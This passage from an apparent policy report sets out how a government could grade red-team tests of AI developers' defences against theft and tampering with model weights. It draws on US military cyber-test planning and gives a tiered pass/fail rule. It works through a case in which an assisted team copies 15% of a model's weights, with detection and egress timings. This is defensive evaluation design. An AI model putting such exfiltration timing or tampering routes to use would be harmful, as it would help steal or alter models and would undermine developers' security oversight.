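| The whole file leaves in four and a half hours | Fail | 50: pass | Fail |
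| The team can't read the weights, but replaces them, and the altered model reaches customers | Fail | 65: pass | Fail |

The any-failure rule and this weighted total each give all five outcomes the same verdict, and only the tiers separate them. A total could still be useful for comparing developers that have avoided every fatal condition, or one developer's results from year to year.

If the list of conditions is incomplete, a tiered rule can also pass a developer that should fail. Without the middle tier, the developer that lost 190 gigabytes would pass, and might even get a good grade for responding quickly. Yet 190 gigabytes is more than enough to hold a quarter of the weights at 4 bits, and for some models, losing a quarter might already be dangerous.

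### What US defence testers settle in advance

The US armed forces also have to decide whether a system has withstood a simulated cyberattack, and they settle much of the basis for that decision beforehand. Their practice may also apply to AI developers, but that is an inference.

For a major weapons programme, the main document is a test and evaluation master plan. According to *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, the plan includes objectives and thresholds, evaluation criteria and decision points. DAU also explains that officials review whether the system meets the plan's entrance criteria before the initial operational test, which examines it in realistic use. Officials can therefore hold back a system that isn't ready, rather than argue after a failure about whether it was ready.

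The Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024) requires the plan for an individual test to list the conditions and objective of each planned attack technique. The plan must also record the testers' assumptions, the limitations of the test, how they will judge the severity of weaknesses, and what will need retesting. The manual still lets a cyber team explore within limits such as safety and law, so testers can fix the criteria without scripting the attack.

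It also requires officials to check that testers can evaluate the requirements "with statistical confidence". By that standard, "Lose no more than 200 gigabytes to this team in 12 weeks" is a much better requirement than "Keep out criminal gangs", although one exercise would still provide little confidence about the result of the next.

Some requirements include a time limit. *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), covers tests during a system's development. Testers measure whether the system can prevent, detect, contain and recover from the loss of critical functions "in required mission timelines". Just as those deadlines depend on the mission, a deadline for stopping a copy of the weights should depend on the volume limit and the transfer rate. The eight hours in the exercise were not set this way.

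The *Cyber Survivability Test and Evaluation Handbook* (2025) from OPTEVFOR, the US Navy's operational test force, gives the most detailed account of the process. It says planning should start at least nine months before a test, and that large ships may need more than 12. Planning then goes through a series of checkpoints. To pass the one that defines the attack, planners must identify the possible routes, the test objectives, the places where the red team will connect and anything it may not touch. Disagreements go into a shared log, and the two sides' leaders take up any their staff can't resolve.

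The rules on forbidden targets would be particularly useful for AI developers. The office that runs the programme can declare a component off-limits, but it must give a written reason, such as danger to life or irreversible damage, and a lack of spare parts isn't enough. Nobody may then touch the component until the test ends, and the planners must record a limitation if excluding it leaves them without data they need for a verdict. A separate category covers systems that the red team may pass through but not target, which might suit a cloud company's equipment.

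An AI developer could reasonably bar testers from the servers that handle customer requests. But if those servers hold a copy of the weights, a pass should cover only the other copies.

After the attack, a scoring board checks whether the testers collected all the required data and whether they departed from the plan. It should finish within 30 days of receiving the data for a single system, or 45 for a whole platform such as a ship. After several further reviews, the force's director has to agree to the conclusions. When OPTEVFOR staff judge how severe a weakness is, they consider what access, passwords and knowledge an attacker would need, and which capabilities the testers assumed instead of demonstrating. These assumptions play much the same role as leg-ups.

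The Navy settles the scope, objectives and data in advance, but the final verdict still requires considerable judgement. Some judgement is unavoidable for a warship because the effect of an attack depends on the mission. A test of weight theft can instead use a number as its main result, because referees can measure how much data arrived.

DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, reported that cyber weaknesses had repeatedly been a major reason for judging a system not survivable. This is closer to a fatal condition than to a weighted total, although other reasons may also have contributed to those verdicts.

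Under the Navy's rules, a bad verdict is also hard to remove. Testers can verify that a programme has fixed particular weaknesses, but this doesn't change "Not Cyber Survivable" to "Cyber Survivable". Changing an unsatisfactory result normally takes a formal new phase of testing. The same distinction would help with model weights. If a repeat attack fails, the developer has shown that it closed one route, but another red team with a free choice of routes might find a different one. An earlier "fail" should therefore stand until the developer passes a new test.

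The Navy's system gives credit for recovery, which makes sense for a ship that can restore its computers and complete its mission, but not for stolen weights. The Navy system also has the programme under test pay for the test, and late payment can lead to cancellation. A government testing AI developers should pay for the red team, so that a reluctant developer can't delay the attack by withholding money.

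### Why the choices have to come first

After the exercise, three criteria give a fail and three give a pass, so whoever chooses the criterion decides the verdict. The developer could argue in good faith that nobody can run 15% of a model and that its staff met the deadline. An official could reply, also in good faith, that the team read the weights and took 15 times the amount that RAND doubted would be useful. Both arguments have some merit, so the dispute would be hard to settle once a company's reputation depended on the answer.

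| What to settle | Choice for this exercise | Likely dispute if left open |
|---|---|---|
| Loss condition | Readable weight data reaches the red team, each piece counted once | Whether reaching the store was already a loss |
| Volume limits | 20 GB and 200 GB | Whether 300 GB is enough to matter |
| Time limit | None for theft; referees record the times | Whether a seven-hour response excuses the loss |
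| Leg-ups | The verdict applies to an attacker who starts with the same help | Whether anything after the leg-up counts |
| Grounds for an indeterminate result | A published list, such as a warning to the defenders or a fault in the team's equipment | Whether a mistake by the referees cancels the fail |
| Who decides | A named official who didn't run the attack | Whether the testers are judging their own work |
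| Claim | Draft wording for each possible result | Whether "failed" applies to all criminal gangs |

The leg-up, the help that the control team may give the testers, could cause the most trouble here. If the verdict applies only to attackers with the same help, the 300-gigabyte loss stays on the record, but the developer isn't blamed for a theft by unaided outsiders. The control team has to know that the verdict will be limited in this way before it decides whether to give any help.

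Similarly, an error in the test should make a result indeterminate only if it helped the side that the result favours. For example, if someone warns the defenders and they stop the attack, the result is weak evidence of how they would perform on an ordinary day, so it should be indeterminate. But if they lose 300 gigabytes even after the warning, the failure should stand.

Developers should have a chance to comment on all these choices. In their study of US compliance regimes, Mitch and colleagues identify two guiding principles. One is engagement with the affected firms, partly because it makes a regime look more legitimate to those firms. The other is proportionality, which means matching the requirements to a firm's risk and its capacity to meet them. Developers will ask for generous limits, so the government should publish its reasons for the limits it chooses.

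The nuclear regulator's three-outcome procedure is a precedent for publishing a rule early. The NRC issued it in September 2025, more than three months before it took effect, and had trained its inspectors that May. The agency also removed the restriction that had kept earlier versions from the public. The procedure lets managers investigate further if an exercise reveals a flaw that the rules don't cover. A government testing AI developers would need a similar clause, but should use it to order repairs or another test, not to reverse a verdict.

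### An illustrative rule

The following rule combines these choices. The ruling official would apply the steps in order:

1. Check the test. If an event on the published list could have changed a result, declare that result indeterminate and order a repeat.
2. Check the fatal conditions for theft and tampering separately. The developer fails on theft if more than 10% of the weights reach the red team in readable form by any combination of routes. It fails on tampering if it approves an altered model for release, if staff miss a change to a model in service for more than 24 hours, or if the team can alter both a model and the records used to check it.
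3. Check the middle tier. If between 1% and 10% of the weights reached the team, withhold a pass until the developer closes the route and a repeat attack fails.
4. Otherwise, record a pass for each threat that the team actually tested.
5. Report everything else as findings, including access, reading, response times and the stage that each attempt reached.
6. State what help the team had, how long it worked and what it didn't test.

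In the worked exercise, none of the listed events spoiled the test. The developer fails on theft because the team removed 300 gigabytes, which is over the limit of 200. It passes on altering stored weights and gets no result on poisoned training data, because nobody tried to poison the data. The official statement might read: "A team that received an administrator's login removed 15% of the weights in seven hours but could not alter the stored weights."

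The statement also needs to record that the team hadn't reached the weights unaided when it received the leg-up, about five weeks into the test. A verdict on outsiders over the full 12 weeks would require a second team that received no help.

Faster detection would have changed the result. With a two-hour response, staff had to notice the copying within two hours and 40 minutes to keep the loss below 200 gigabytes. They noticed it after five hours, when about 214 gigabytes had gone, so even an instant cut-off would have been too late. To stay below 20 gigabytes and pass without a repeat attack, they would have had to notice and stop the copying within 28 minutes. An egress limit might be easier to achieve than a night shift that can respond that quickly.

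A fixed limit will sometimes treat nearly identical results differently, giving a developer that loses 199 gigabytes another chance and failing one that loses 201. The practical difference can be small because both developers must close the route and face a repeat attack. The government could also scale any penalty to the size of the loss, in line with the graduated penalties in Mitch and colleagues' strictest regime.

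The government will need to revise the limits as compression improves. Suppose a red team removes 150 gigabytes, and a week later researchers show that 5% of a similar model's weights is enough to rebuild most of its abilities. For the tested model, 5% would be 100 gigabytes. The developer should keep the middle-tier result that the published rule gives it, and the government should lower the limit for the next round of tests. But the developer should immediately close the route the red team used, because a thief could already take advantage of the new finding.
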